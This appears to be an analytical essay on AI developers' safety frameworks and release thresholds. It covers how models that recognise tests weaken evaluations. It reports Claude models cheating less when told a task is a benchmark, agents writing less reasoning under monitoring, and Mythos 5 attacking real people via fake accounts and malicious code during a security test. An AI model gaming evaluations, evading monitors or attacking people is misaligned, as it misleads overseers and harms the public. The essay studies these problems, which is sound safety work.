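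xAI explained how it had chosen the restricted topics. With outside experts, it identified critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, such as acquiring a listed pathogen. But the passages that set the limits don't explain why they are 1 in 20 and 1 in 2, or how many queries a model must face. A model that answers 4 of 100 restricted queries meets the limit with a rate of 4%, yet its true rate could be about 9% at 95% confidence. By the 3/n bound, the company would need about 60 queries without a single answer to show that the rate is below 5%.

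Even an exact rate of 1 in 20 could mean different things. If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tries 14 times has a better than even chance of getting an answer. Or the model might always answer one type of dangerous query and never answer the others. In the earlier risk calculation, 5% was the share of people who got past the safeguards, and whether that was low enough depended on how many people tried and how much the model helped those who succeeded.

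In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI companies, criticised xAI's limits. It pointed out that xAI had not specified whether the limit on restricted queries applies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. It also objected to how xAI treated the MASK results of a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. xAI had decided that the results raised no serious concerns because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant, but the MASK limit contained no exception for such models.

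Both limits are missing from the June 2026 version. xAI (2026) now applies "a margin of security", without stating its size, and makes the final decision by overall judgement. The new document takes much of its terminology from the EU Code and refers to estimates of the probability and severity of harm, so on paper xAI has moved from tuned limits towards an uncertainty model. But xAI doesn't explain why it dropped the limits, and outsiders no longer have a number to check a release against.

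xAI also commits to a full assessment of its models at least once a year, with smaller tests after events such as an update or a serious incident. A longer interval needs a larger buffer. In the 60-point example, a developer that tested only once a year would need a buffer of about 36 points instead of 23, if progress in each half-year is independent.

Other developers' frameworks have similar gaps. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score was 34%, for Anthropic, and the median was 18%. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice.

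None of the twelve developers expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. It did have a numerical threshold for AI that improves itself: a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Yet Stelling and colleagues found no developer that showed in advance that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk within a stated limit. Ten of the twelve also paid little or no attention to outside changes, such as more skilled attackers, that can make a threshold outdated even if the model stays the same.

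OpenAI and Anthropic also had clauses that let them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do. Structural engineers also based their reliability targets on existing practice, but they had decades of experience with buildings that stayed up. If AI developers all compare themselves with one another, their standards could fall together.

Developers revise these documents often, so some of the details from 2025 are probably out of date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic also gives its estimates in words. It considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, meaning harmful goals or tendencies that affect their behaviour in general. It supports this with four claims, from each of which it concludes only that such misalignment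 is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they are independent. If each of four pieces cuts the odds of misalignment to a third of what they were, together they cut the odds to 1/81 of their starting value. But if one hidden problem makes two of the pieces worthless, the odds fall only to 1/9 of that value. The report lists a possible problem of this kind among its limitations: models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

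### Models that recognise tests

Developers who base a release threshold on test results assume that the model will behave in use as it did in the tests. xAI warned in 2025 that a model may change its behaviour, intentionally or not, if it can recognise a test. In that case, the model itself contributes to the distribution shift between testing and use.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make these systems possible to oversee are weakening. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than they expected. In one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of runs,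 according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often recognition affects behaviour. It uses interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for signs that the model treats a situation as a test. A second model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the signs were connected to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes results showing that 43% of transcripts reached that score for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. This is a stricter measure than AISI's 96%, which counts every run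 in which the model considered the possibility. To set a margin, developers would need to know how much recognition changes the model's behaviour and in which direction, but cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of either.

A small experiment gives a rough idea of how much knowing about a test might change a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) examines whether Claude models cheat less when they know they are being tested. The researcher gave the models a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

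| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The researcher calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and the researcher picked the line because it had seemed especially revealing in earlier work. The 34% may also underestimate cheating in real use, because Fable 5.2 may sometimes have suspected a test even without the line.

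Suppose a developer releases a model only if it cheats in fewer than 10% of tests. The model recognises 96% of the tests as tests and cheats in 7% of those, and it cheats in 34% of the rest. Its overall rate is 0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34% = 8.1%, so it passes. If it never mistakes real work for a test, it will cheat in 34% of real tasks. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different experiments and considering that a test is possible is not the same as recognising one. Running more tests would not help this developer, because they would only measure the 8.1% more precisely. Reweighting the tests would not help much either, because if the model can tell nearly all tests from real use, few tests resemble real use.

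A correction tuned on one model can also fail on the next. Fable 5.1 cheated 1.08 times as often without the line as with it. A developer who applied that factor to Fable 5.2's 7% cheating rate with the line would predict a rate of 7.5% without it, less than a quarter of the measured 34%. Recognition can also exaggerate progress. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the cheating rate fell by 87% with the line but only 40% without it.

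In July 2026, during one of AISI's security tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test through the software they used. Newer models behaved better when researchers examined them afterwards. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this was because of better training or because the models detected that they were in a test. A developer would need to know which explanation is correct before reducing a safety margin for the newer models.

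However, recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that attacks because it thinks nobody is real could behave worse in tests than in ordinary use. A correction that assumes better behaviour in tests would then adjust the results in the wrong direction. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in tests as important evidence, even if the model's reasoning refers to a simulation.

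The 96% figure makes a good test result weaker evidence of good behaviour in use, though nobody has reliably measured how much weaker. It does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves worse after release, because a model can suspect it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would, as Anthropic asks Claude to do in its guidelines.

The effect also depends on what the test measures. A model can hide an ability but can't easily fake one it lacks, so a high score on a dangerous skill is still informative. Developers mainly need a margin for scores that are too low. Honesty and obedience are easier to fake, so developers could test each new model for them with and without cues that it is being tested, and use the difference to revise the margin. Under Measure 7.6 of the EU Code, a large difference could itself be grounds for updating the Model Report, because it would cast doubt on the tests behind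 the original decision.
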